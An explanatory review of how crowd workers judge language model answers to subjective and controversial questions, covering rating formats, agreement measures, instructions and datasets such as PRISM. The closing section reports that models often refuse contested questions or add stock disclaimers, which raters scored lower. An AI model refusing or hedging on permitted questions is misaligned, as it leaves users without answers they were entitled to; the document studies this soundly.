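# How Crowd Workers Judge Language Model Answers to Subjective and Controversial Questions

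## What raters are asked to do and how their judgements are used

Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pay large numbers of people to read and judge what the models write. Many of these people are crowd workers, who find the job on an online platform and earn money per task or by the hour. Specialists, researchers and ordinary users also judge answers, and the word "rater" covers all of them. Developers use the judgements to adjust a model during development and to measure how well the finished model does. Most of this work concerns ordinary requests such as summaries, stories and emails. Some of it concerns contested questions, such as those about abortion, immigration or religion, on which informed people disagree because their values differ and not only because facts are missing.

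### From the platform to the rating

A developer that wants to know how people react to a model's answers to a prompt such as "Should abortion be legal?" first needs to recruit workers. Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, pays per task, while clients on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, can easily pay by the hour. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe using workers from both to train an early assistant at the AI company Anthropic. They found it easier to get very good conversations from the hourly workers, but the MTurk workers were much faster and supplied about 80% of the data.

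The worker reads the instructions and opens a chat window. In Anthropic's version, the worker writes the prompt, and two answers appear side by side. If the prompt is a controversial yes-or-no question, answer A might set out the main arguments on each side and decline to choose, while answer B says yes and gives reasons. Under the criterion in the instructions, the worker should pick the more helpful and honest answer. The worker clicks one of a row of buttons running from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B, and the conversation continues from the chosen answer. Bai and colleagues discarded every comparison in which the worker had clicked one of the buttons for the weakest preferences.

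This task is a pairwise comparison. The main alternative is a rating scale, on which the rater scores one answer at a time. The two formats do not always favour the same answer. OpenAI combined scoring with comparison for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that raters scored each answer from 1 to 7, ticked a series of yes/no boxes, and then ranked all the answers to the prompt. One box recorded whether the answer expressed an opinion, and another whether it expressed a moral judgement. A rater would have ticked at least the first for Answer B. Such answers were too rare for either box to show a statistically significant difference between models, which suggests that contested questions made up a small part of what these raters saw.

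### Two uses of the same click

The first use is training. The developer gathers many thousands of choices. Ouyang and colleagues had rankings for about 33,000 prompts, with four to nine answers each, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict from the text alone how well people would rate an answer. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This is preference training, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. At this stage the reward model replaces the crowd workers, scoring answers to prompts they never saw. If raters mostly chose answers like A, the language model will tend to give balanced answers to everyone who asks about abortion, and probably about other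 contested questions too.

The number of people who rate each comparison therefore matters. Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor label most comparisons in the InstructGPT data because of cost. When several people rate the same pair, developers need a rule for combining the ratings into one label. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, describe majority vote as the standard rule. Under majority vote, a pair that split five raters three to two gets the same label as a pair on which all five agreed.

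The second use of the judgements is to test the finished model. Workers compare its answers with those of another model, and the developer counts the wins. Bai and colleagues converted these counts into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, in which a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. Ratings can also serve as the reference that a model has to match. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters read short scenarios, ten raters to each, and chose the preferable of two actions. The researchers treated the outcome as human "ground truth". Raters could also give a neutral answer, which counted as half a vote for each action, so a five-to-five split gave the same result as ten neutral answers.

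A rating collected to train a model may not mean the same thing as one collected to test it. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating the finished models. They said that putting harmlessness first in training would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later, and that the ordering in the tests reflected their actual priorities.

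### Questions with and without an answer key

Developers can check raters with factual questions that have known answers, such as the year the US Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade* (1973). Bai and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which researchers carefully label a small set of "golden" items, mix them into every worker's queue, and compare the worker's labels with their own. A worker who keeps marking wrong dates as correct is careless or badly informed, and the developer can retrain or drop them.

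One of the datasets that Zhang and colleagues analysed includes the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" The answer is a matter of taste, so two raters can disagree and both be right about what they like. A chatbot could in principle give each of them the answer they prefer.

The abortion prompt has no answer key either, but here people on each side generally think the other side is mistaken, and because a law binds everybody, letting each person have their own answer does not settle the matter. To set a golden label for "Should abortion be legal?", the researcher would have to decide which side is correct, and the check would then measure whether workers share the researcher's politics. In practice, a single answer can also mix categories. If answer B cites a country's law, a rater can look up that law but cannot look up whether the verdict it is meant to support is correct.

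Even for factual questions, an answer key is of limited use unless raters check it. Bai and colleagues told workers that lying is not helpful and that they should reward honest answers. Workers still often preferred answers with broken web links, even though checking a link takes only a few seconds.

Golden labels did not suit open conversation. When Bai and colleagues had workers review each other's choices, workers who raised difficult topics more often got lower agreement scores, because the choice between the two answers was harder. This matters for contested questions because a developer who dismissed workers for low agreement would have dismissed some of the people who asked the hard questions. The team instead checked how well the workers wrote, on the conjecture that people who write well and hold interesting conversations are also better judges of answers. That is plausible, but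 they report no direct test of it.

### What a rating may express

Suppose the worker picks answer B. She may have judged it better than A because it was clearer and better informed. She may favour legal abortion and have rewarded the answer that agreed with her. Or she may have been hurrying, or have had no view about which answer was better and clicked because the form required a choice. Survey researchers call this last kind of response a non-attitude. The dataset records that B beat A in all of these cases, without distinguishing between them.

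The evidence on this subject repeatedly raises the question of whether a rating reflects the quality of the answer, the rater's own opinion or noise, which matters because each calls for different treatment. Adding raters improves the estimate of quality and helps to average out noise if the noise is random. When raters differ in opinion, adding more only shows more precisely how they divide, and somebody still has to decide whose opinion, if anyone's, the model should follow.

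Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that standard preference training assumes that each rater has a preference about the answer, that the task captures it, and that aggregating ratings recovers the true signal when raters disagree. They accept this as a reasonable approximation when raters understand the criterion in the same way, hold views that persist over time, and use a form that does not distort those views. These conditions plausibly hold when raters choose between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one, but are much less certain to hold when they judge political neutrality or harmfulness. Much of the argument rests on research into opinion surveys, and they concede that comparing two concrete texts is sometimes a more direct task than stating a view on an abstract issue. Only repeated and varied ratings can establish how far the survey findings apply to model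 answers.

Researchers can partly separate workers' opinions from their judgements of an answer by asking about each. In the crowd study for the persuasion paper *I understand your perspective* (2026), workers read an online post and two replies, one by a person and one by a language model. They first said whether they agreed with each text, then which reply was more likely to change the poster's mind. A worker could therefore disagree with a reply and still judge it more persuasive. Workers' opinions may still influence the second judgement, but recording them separately lets analysts check whether they did. The study also included two simple attention checks, which can catch workers who are not reading but not those who read carefully and choose based on their own opinions.

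### Measuring agreement

When there is no answer key, researchers rely instead on inter-rater agreement, the extent to which different people judge the same answer alike. The obvious measure is the percentage of cases in which two raters give the same judgement, but it can overstate how much they agree.

Take two raters who each read the same 100 answers. Each calls 80 acceptable and 20 unacceptable, and they agree on 74. That sounds respectable. But two people who ignored the answers and said "acceptable" at random 80% of the time would also agree often: both would say "acceptable" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and "unacceptable" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which makes 68%. The real raters beat chance by six points out of a possible 32. Cohen's kappa is that fraction:

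kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.19

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The value is low here because the raters often disagree about which answers to reject, which the 74% doesn't show. With these totals, the second rater accepts 13 of the 20 answers that the first rejects. If each rater had called half the answers acceptable, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 74% would have given a kappa of 0.48.

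Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among any number of raters by comparing the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It can also be used with ordered scales, where it treats a gap between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5. Some versions of kappa also weight disagreements by size. Zhang and colleagues report weighted kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compared each pair of answers, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, in which three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5. Both datasets cover general requests, so these low values are not limited to political questions.

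Raters are unlikely to reach an alpha near 1 even on tasks that have a correct answer. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) had academics record what research papers disclose about their raters, a largely factual task with detailed written rules. The human coders reached an alpha of 0.585.

Kappa and alpha measure how much raters agree but not why, which matters a great deal for contested questions. Two raters with firm and opposite views on abortion can produce the same kappa as two raters who are guessing. Similarly, a panel that leans one way politically may show high agreement because its members share an opinion. Telling these cases apart requires more information, such as the raters' own views or a second rating by the same person.

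### The raters of 2022

Two 2022 papers, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, describe in unusual detail how a company collects ratings, and later work still cites them.

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelling workers. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text, including political text, and ranked answers by quality. OpenAI's researchers compared the results with their own labels, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. The raters were therefore chosen partly because they agreed with the researchers. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts and said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. Of the 19 raters who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35. The published results do not cover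 religion or political views, which would be the most useful things to know about people rating an answer on abortion.

The raters' written instructions defined three criteria (helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness) and gave examples of each. In borderline cases, raters were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant trying to help them.

At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues recruited US-based MTurk workers with the platform's "Masters" qualification and freelancers from Upwork, and sent the most important tasks to a group of around 30. They mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a diverse crowd would make up for the lack of close checking. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful of its two answers.

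The published agreement figures are plain percentages. The last column of the table below converts them roughly to kappa, assuming two equally likely options and no ties. The table also includes a third project, *Safe RLHF* (2023), which asked crowd workers to judge helpfulness and safety separately and, for comparison, to give one overall preference.

| Source | Who agrees with whom | Agreement | Rough kappa |
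|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Raters who supplied training data, with each other | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Separate raters kept out of training, with each other | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues | Anthropic researchers with crowd workers | about 63% | 0.26 |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowd workers, one overall preference | 61.65% | 0.23 |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowd workers, helpfulness only | 69.00% | 0.38 |
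| *Safe RLHF* | Crowd workers, safety only | 66.53% | 0.33 |

The OpenAI and Anthropic rows are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's figures measure agreement among raters, while Anthropic's measures agreement between crowd workers and the company's own researchers, on different prompts. Bai and colleagues did, however, call their own figure poor compared with those of similar projects. The second row is evidence against the idea that OpenAI's screening test inflated agreement by selecting like-minded people, since the separate group came from the same vendors, did not take the test, and agreed slightly more. None of these percentages covers contested questions alone, and agreement on those could well be lower.

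### Rater pools in 2025 and 2026

Less information is public about current commercial models. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed developers' published documents on six model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The form of the rating task was mostly clear, but there was limited information about how companies choose and train raters or how raters' backgrounds might affect the data. Recent documents often did not disclose how companies collected human feedback at all, so the public generally cannot find out who judged a 2025 model's answers on a topic such as abortion.

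Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers frequently stated how raters were recruited and how much material they labelled, but often left out pay, training, demographics and even the scores for agreement between raters, especially when the purpose was to evaluate a model. Reporting improved unevenly over the period.

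The rater pools that researchers do describe vary widely. *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people try to find out whether they are talking to a machine, recruited participants through the platform Prolific in March and April 2026 and paid them £12 an hour. According to its documentation, one limitation is that participants from a single platform are active internet users who chose the task and are working for pay. The same limitation applies to most crowd studies of political answers.

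*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, which used a much larger pool of raters. A labelling vendor hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, at $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. The instructions were to choose according to their own opinion, not an external rubric. Ouyang and colleagues, by contrast, had asked their raters to work out what the user wanted and judge the answer against a written standard.

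## Rating formats and written criteria

Before rating begins, a developer decides whether raters should follow their own opinion or a written standard. The developer also chooses the format, such as having raters pick between two answers, give a number, move a slider or explain themselves in words. Both decisions affect the result, so a published score is hard to interpret without knowing them.

### What each format records

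Suppose ten people compare the two answers to "Should abortion be legal?", where A sets out both sides and B says yes. Six slightly prefer B, while four find B offensive and strongly prefer A. A pairwise comparison records that B won six to four, but not how strongly the four objected. Graded buttons like Anthropic's capture some of that intensity, although one worker's "strong" may be another's "slight". Comparisons also don't record whether either answer was good. A rater who finds both answers biased still has to pick the less biased one, and the result looks the same as a choice between two excellent answers. The main advantage of comparison is that it doesn't matter how generously people mark, since a harsh rater and a lenient one can both say that A is better.

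A rating scale records how good a rater thinks each answer is. On a 5-point scale, a rater might give answer A a 4 and answer B a 2, or A a 2 and B a 1, while a plain comparison would record both cases as a win for A. Ratings also let the developer see whether answers about immigration score worse overall than answers about religion. But if a harsh rater's 3 means the same as a lenient rater's 5, an answer's average depends partly on who rated it. Subtracting each rater's average helps correct for this, but it also removes a real difference if one rater happened to get worse answers.

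A five-point scale is also coarse, especially if people mostly give high scores. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), MTurk workers scored answers to general requests from 1 to 7. About 80% of the answers scored above the midpoint, and a large share got a 7. The middle of a scale is ambiguous too, since a 3 out of 5 for fairness could mean "fair in parts", "about average" or "no idea". The length of the scale can also affect the model that a developer trains on the scores.

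On an unnumbered slider, raters mark a position on a line between two labelled ends, and the software stores it as a number they never see. PRISM, a large dataset of people's conversations with language models, used one. A slider allows finer distinctions than a row of boxes and produces fewer ties, but some of that precision is false, because the difference between 71 and 68 may reflect only where the rater's hand stopped. Analysts who convert slider positions into choices between answers have to decide how large a gap counts as a preference. Sliders also don't correct for some raters being more generous than others, since two people can place the same opinion at different points on the line.

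Ties and "don't know" options both let raters avoid picking a winner, but they mean different things. A rater who finds A and B equally fair has made a judgement, while one who has never thought about abortion law may have none to report. If the form has only a tie button, the second rater will probably press it. If it has neither option, she will have to pick a winner without having an opinion, and her answer will be a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues point to survey research in which adding "I don't know" greatly changed the distribution of answers, which suggests that non-attitudes are common when a form omits it.

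Developers nevertheless have reasons to discourage both options. Hurried workers can use them to skip hard cases, and the usual way of training a reward model on choices can't use ties because neither answer is preferred. Bansal and colleagues allowed workers to rate two answers as equal, and the combined judgment was a tie for 31% of pairs. Discarding those pairs would have lost a lot of data, but forcing workers to choose would have added preferences they had not expressed.

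Free text is the only format that directly records the reasons raters give. "B answers the question and A dodges it" is a judgement of quality, while "B is right" is closer to the rater's own opinion, and an empty box may be a sign of noise. But somebody has to sort the comments into categories before anyone can count them, which is another rating task with its own disagreements. People also don't always know why they preferred something, and writing takes time. Bansal and colleagues had workers explain a few of their judgements but removed the explanation box for large-scale collection.

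### When scores and choices conflict

If both formats measured the same thing without error, the answer with the higher score would also win the comparison. Bansal and colleagues tested this on 500 pairs of answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. Thirteen workers scored the answers one at a time and another thirteen compared them in pairs. Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined the judgements of three of them. The table gives the share of all pairs with each combination of scoring result and comparison result.

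| | Choice: equal | Choice: answer 1 | Choice: answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Answer 1 scored higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Answer 2 scored higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Scores and choices gave the same verdict on 40.6% of pairs. Most conflicts were mild. In 45% of all pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, while in 14.2% the two formats produced opposite winners. Among pairs that had a winner under both formats, about a third had different winners. Given how often each verdict occurred, chance alone would have produced agreement on about 33% of pairs, so the kappa between the two formats is only about 0.11.

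The conflict rate of roughly 60% is weak evidence that the format causes the conflict, because the workers who scored and the workers who chose were different people, and different people disagree even when they do the same task. Bansal and colleagues found that one worker's choice matched the majority choice of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. Under the same half-credit rule, the table above gives 63.1% agreement between scores and choices. Scores and choices from different people therefore agreed about as much as choices from different people did. The format may still have contributed, because the two figures are not strictly comparable. Three workers' combined judgements should be steadier than one worker's.

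Other results suggest that format does matter. GPT-3.5, a language model, scored and compared a larger set of answers for the same project, and its scores conflicted with its choices on 58% of 42,000 comparisons, mostly through ties. Disagreement between people can't explain this, because the same model made both sets of judgements. The researchers also collected scores for answers shown side by side, which conflicted with the scores for each answer alone on 58% of 500 pairs. Both sets of scores used numbers from 1 to 7, so seeing the other answer may matter as much as switching from a number to a choice, though two rounds of scoring answers alone would also have conflicted on some pairs.

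Conflicts were more common when the two answers were close in quality, and the workers' explanations suggest that people weigh different features in these cases. In one case, the workers who compared the answers preferred the denser one and called the other dull. The workers who scored them separately marked the denser answer down heavily for being dense and not following the request, and gave the other an average score.

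The format can also change which model appears to be better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5 and another on its choices between answers, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers to a prompt. People judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When they compared answers directly, the choice-trained system looked clearly better, raising the win rate by 11.2 percentage points over Alpaca alone, while the score-trained system raised it by 5.3. When they scored the answers instead, the two systems looked nearly equal, with gains of 4.3 points for the choice-trained system and 5 for the score-trained one.

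Psychologists have known since the 1970s that a person may choose one option over another and then give the rejected option a higher number. Ghafouri and colleagues cite these preference reversals as evidence that people often form a preference while answering. Bansal and colleagues used general requests as prompts, so their percentages may not apply to contested questions. Seeing a balanced answer next to B could make it more obvious that B takes a side, which would widen the gap between formats. But firm opinions could narrow the gap, because someone who strongly objects to B will probably object in any format.

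### The rater's own view or a written rule

The wording of the task matters at least as much as the format. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of instruction. Under descriptive instructions, raters give their own views, so the result is a kind of opinion survey. Under prescriptive instructions, they apply a written rule regardless of their own views.

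They illustrated the difference by randomly assigning 60 raters to three groups of 20 and having every rater label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The table shows Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
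| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The raters with only a short definition agreed with each other no more than those who gave their personal feelings, and the two groups tended to disagree about the same posts. Asking about "criteria" therefore did little to raise agreement unless raters also had detailed guidelines. Crowd workers who get only one sentence about what "biased" or "harmful" means are probably giving their own views, even if a study treats their answers as applications of a standard.

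High agreement shows that raters applied the rule consistently, but not that the rule was good. Guidelines that classed every post with a swear word as hateful would also produce a high kappa. A written rule does have the advantage that outsiders can read it and object to it. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to choose which belief goes into the guidelines, that no guidelines cover every case, and that raters fill the gaps with their own judgement.

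Disagreement also means something different under each kind of instruction. When raters apply a rule, disagreement means that somebody made a mistake or the rule was unclear, and the developer can fix either. When raters give their own views, disagreement may be what the researchers wanted to measure, and a low kappa is a poor measure of data quality. Taking a majority vote then defeats the purpose because it discards the minority's views. A proper survey of opinion also needs dozens or hundreds of people for each item, which is expensive. Röttger and colleagues cite a study by Sap and colleagues in which 641 people judged the toxicity of only 15 texts.

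Röttger and colleagues mainly complain that most datasets neither properly encourage workers to use their own judgment nor properly hold them to one standard. Anthropic's 2022 data arguably fit this description, since workers used their own sense of "helpful" but the company treated the results as a single standard. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) concludes that most hate speech datasets should ideally be prescriptive, since their purpose requires consistent labels, but that many use definitions loose enough to let in unintended subjectivity. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) ties the choice to the intended use. A team building a content moderation system would write strict guidelines, while a team studying what people believe might define hate only loosely.

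A strict rule can keep raters' politics out of their judgments of even very contested material if the rule concerns the text and not the issue. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) tests whether a model keeps the same position when prompts push it in opposite directions. One prompt tells the model to explain why it believes sweatshops are a net negative for workers, and the other why it believes they are a necessary part of economic development. Human annotators read both answers and mark them as in agreement, in disagreement or neither. Under the guidelines, two answers agree if both call something wrong, even for different reasons, and disagree if one calls it right and the other calls it wrong, whatever their reasons. The annotators do not say what they think of sweatshops or which answer is better.

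Professional annotators in the United States applied these rules to 200 pairs of answers, 50 from each of four sets that the researchers had built to produce a known result. On a scale from 0 (constant contradiction) to 100 (full consistency), the annotators' judgements came to 3, 99, 100 and 51, against expected values of 0, 100, 100 and 50. Contested material can therefore have an answer key, as long as annotators are asked what the text says. However, these were mostly clear cases, and answers that hedge or change the subject would probably be harder to classify.

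However, the ratings do not measure whether an answer is accurate, fair or well written. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a model could score highly while holding values that many people find undesirable. The scoring rule also contains value judgements. It gives full marks to two refusals and a low score to a model that writes a good case for whichever side the user requests, although a student preparing for a debate might want such a model.

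### Predicting what other people would like

Researchers can also ask raters to predict other people's preferences. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *COMPO*, trained models to write answers suited to particular Reddit communities. They could not recruit enough members of each community to judge the answers, so they hired Reddit users through Prolific who roughly matched the membership. For a conservative forum, for example, they looked for people who described themselves as conservative. Raters who didn't already use the forum spent five to ten minutes reading it before judging the answers.

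The raters saw two answers and decided which would get more upvotes in that community. The guidelines told them to ignore their personal preference and, if they were unsure, to imagine a typical member. They could call a tie, but they had to do so for fewer than 10% of pairs.

Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.36 across eight communities. It was 0.58 for the history forum, 0.31 for the conservative one, 0.28 for a forum for asking liberals questions, and 0.26 for one on managing money in poverty. Even these modest figures are probably too high, because the researchers started each batch with four raters, added more when agreement was low, and then kept the three who agreed most with each other.

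This design is attractive for contested questions because a liberal and a conservative can in principle give the same answer to "What would conservatives upvote?" The question is also factual, so researchers could test raters on comments that Reddit users have already voted on, though not on new model answers that nobody has posted. The low agreement suggests that people are not very good at this kind of prediction, or at least that they imagine different typical members. Raters from outside the community may also rely on a stereotype of it. Kumar and colleagues call the ratings a proxy and accept that they may not match the communities' real preferences. Upvotes measure popularity, so even a perfect prediction would not show that an answer was accurate or fair.

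### One word, several meanings

Raters may also disagree because they understand the criterion differently. For example, a user might write that she is pregnant and unsure whether to have an abortion. One answer explains the law and the medical risks, another acknowledges how distressing the decision is, and a third tells her how to book an appointment with a counsellor. Three raters have to pick the most helpful one. If the first takes "helpful" to mean informative, the second supportive and the third actionable, they will pick three different answers even if they agree about abortion and about what each answer does well.

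Ghafouri and colleagues use these three readings of "helpful" to explain measurement non-invariance, a term from psychological testing for when different groups understand the same criterion differently. Averaging these raters' scores mixes answers to three different questions. If one group reads "helpful" as informative and another as supportive, a difference in their scores may look like a difference in values even though it comes partly from how they understand the word.

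Repeating the task does not reveal that the three raters understand the word differently. Each could make the same choice a month later, because each has a firm preference and a settled interpretation. Consistent choices are good evidence that a rater isn't guessing, but they don't show that raters interpret the word the same way.

To find out whether groups interpret a word like "helpful" differently, researchers can ask raters what they took it to mean. They can also use differential item functioning analysis, in which they match people from different groups who give similar ratings overall and check whether the groups still rate a particular item differently. With factor analysis, they can compare which ratings rise and fall together in each group. If "helpful" moves with "informative" in one group and with "kind" in another, the groups are probably using the word differently. Both statistical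 methods need several related ratings from each person, so a dataset with one click per answer is not enough.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that if raters differ in their values, it may be appropriate to give different users different answers, but if they differ in how they read the criterion, the developer should fix the rating form. These two causes can overlap, since someone may read "helpful" as "supportive" because she values kindness over information. Replacing "helpful" with three separate questions would help, but only if raters judge each question independently. When people rate political answers, their scores for approval, fairness and bias tend to be correlated.

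### Deciding which questions are controversial

Researchers who study ratings of controversial answers must first decide which questions are controversial, and this is often a rating task too. *DELPHI* (Sun, Abzaliev and colleagues, 2023), by a team mostly at Apple, used questions from Quora, a question-and-answer site. GPT-3.5 first gave about 483,000 questions a rough controversy score. The researchers then selected 29,201 for human annotation, taking about a third of the questions with the two highest scores and less than 2% of the rest.

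Five in-house annotators rated how likely each question was to cause a strong emotional reaction among the general public and how likely people were to hold diverse and opposing opinions on it. "Does God exist?" is high on both. "What breed of dogs are most cheerful?" divides people without upsetting them, and "Is it ever okay to harm someone for no reason?" provokes emotion but little disagreement. Annotators could also say that they didn't understand a question well enough to decide. A question counted as controversial if it averaged at least 4.0 on both ratings, and 2,281 questions (7.81% of those annotated) met this threshold.

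The true share of controversial questions on Quora is probably much lower than that percentage, because questions that GPT-3.5 had scored 4 or 5 made up 84% of the sample but only 15% of the full collection. The cutoff is also somewhat arbitrary. A question that four annotators rate 4 and the fifth rates 3 has an average of 3.8 and is excluded. Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.35 on both points, so another five annotators could well have moved many borderline questions across the cutoff. The averages were steadier than the individual ratings. When a question appeared twice in different words, its two averages differed by less than one point about 85% of the time.

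The annotators were also predicting other people's reactions, as in the Reddit study. They were native English speakers who had lived for much of their lives in an English-speaking country in Western Europe, and they had the public of the "Western world" in mind. The dataset could easily be missing questions that divide people in India but not in Britain. Because the test measures perceived emotion and disagreement, it can't distinguish disputes about values from heated disputes about facts.

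In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) used GPT-4 to list controversial topics (such as euthanasia for the United States) and uncontroversial ones (such as Thanksgiving) for four countries. The researchers recruited 562 annotators, who rated questions about the controversial topics as significantly more controversial than those about the uncontroversial ones. This confirms that the lists differ on average, but doesn't show that every topic is on the right list.

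Gupta and colleagues selected Wikipedia sections with headings such as "Criticism" or "Scandals" and used a language model to remove those without a real dispute. The resulting issues include the legal rights of fetuses, the quality of film remasters, and the tax exemption of a Formula One race in India. A model's average score over such a collection is a weaker measure of how it handles abortion or religion than the word "controversial" might suggest.

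## Ratings of open conversations: PRISM and its successors

Researchers can let raters decide which questions are controversial rather than choosing them in advance. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked crowd workers to raise something that people in their own community, culture or country would disagree about, and then to rate several language models' replies. The paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and other researchers have since reused the data.

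### How PRISM collected its ratings

Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific in late 2023 and paid them £9 an hour for a task that took about 70 minutes. The participants were born in 75 countries. Roughly half belonged to two samples meant to match the British and American populations by age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers recruited the rest through separate studies in other countries, so that countries with many Prolific workers would not crowd out the others.

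Participants began with a survey about their background, including age, education, ethnicity and religion. They described their values in a few sentences and wrote instructions for how an AI model should behave. They also used sliders to rate how important it was for a model to have qualities such as being factual or creative.

Most participants then talked to the models, producing 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Each person was supposed to hold six conversations, two of each of three types. In unguided conversations, they could ask about anything. In values conversations, they were to raise something important to them, such as religion, family or politics. In controversy conversations, they were to raise something that people around them disagreed about.

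Suppose a participant chooses the controversy type and asks, "Should abortion be legal?" Up to four randomly selected models answer. She rates each answer on an unnumbered slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which gives it a score from 1 to 100. The model she scored highest continues the conversation, giving two answers per turn for her to rate. Afterwards, she uses more sliders to rate that model's first answer on qualities such as factuality and to say how much each quality influenced her choice. Finally, she comments on the whole conversation in her own words.

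This procedure produced 68,371 scored answers. Participants had no guidelines on what made an answer good, so the scores record their own views. Kirk and colleagues preferred scores to rankings partly because scores can be converted into rankings but not the other way round. In hindsight, they thought it might have been better to ask participants to rank the answers, or to collect both scores and rankings.

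### Model rankings by topic and region

The instructions changed what people talked about. Controversy conversations were more often about abortion, gender identity or the Israel–Palestine conflict, and unguided ones about recipes, travel or popular culture. Participants' backgrounds also had some influence. Kirk and colleagues sorted the prompts into 22 topics and estimated how each personal characteristic changed the chance of someone raising each topic. Of these estimates, 11% were statistically significant at the 99% confidence level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. For example, Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region.

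These differences complicate any comparison of models. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, men ask more questions about aliens, and GPT-4 is bad at that subject. Men would then seem to dislike GPT-4 even if they judged its answers exactly as women did. To reduce this problem, they ranked the models using 6,669 conversations in which each participant contributed equal numbers of the three types. This balanced the types of conversation but not the exact topics within them.

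The ranking method treats each pair of scores as a contest that the higher-scored model wins. It then uses a random walk between models that is more likely to move to a model that usually beats the current one. A model's final score is the share of time the walk spends there in the long run. With only two models, if A beats B in 60% of contests, the walk moves from B to A with probability 0.6 and from A to B with probability 0.4, so it spends 60% of the time at A. With more models, beating a strong one raises the final score more than beating a weak one.

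Zephyr-7B, a small open model, ranked high in controversy conversations but not in unguided ones, while the reverse was true of Anthropic's Claude 2. Rankings also varied by region. Compared with their overall ranks, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among participants in the US, Llama-7B seven places lower among those in Asia, and Mistral-7B seven places higher among those in Africa.

The differences between types of conversation are probably more reliable than those between regions, because the same people provided 2,223 conversations of each type, while the regional groups were much smaller. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of 100 participants, the results were so noisy that collective preference was spread fairly evenly across the top ten models. The African study had places for only 88 people, and every eligible African worker on Prolific lived in South Africa.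 Mistral's seven-place rise could therefore be partly chance, and at best it describes South Africans who do paid online tasks.

PRISM's overall ranking also differed from that of Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare models. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, and open models such as Zephyr did significantly better. Kirk and colleagues suggest this could be because Arena users ask more about coding and other practical tasks, or because the two groups of raters differ in background and incentives.

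### Refusals and disclaimers

To find out what else affected the scores, Kirk and colleagues compared answers from GPT-4 and Cohere's Command, then tested the patterns they found on all the answers. Longer answers and those with numbered lists or a closing question to the user tended to score higher, while those with line breaks tended to score lower. Answers with phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" also tended to score lower, and outright refusals lower still.

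This result matters for contested questions because models are most likely to refuse those or say that they have no opinions. But it doesn't show that people want models to take sides. Some participants had asked for neutrality in the instructions they wrote beforehand, where the words "neutral", "unbiased" and "objective" appeared a combined 156 times. Someone who wants a neutral answer on abortion can still be annoyed by a stock phrase about being an AI, and might be satisfied by an answer that sets out both sides without it. The result is also only a correlation, and answers with a disclaimer may have been vaguer or less informative in other ways.

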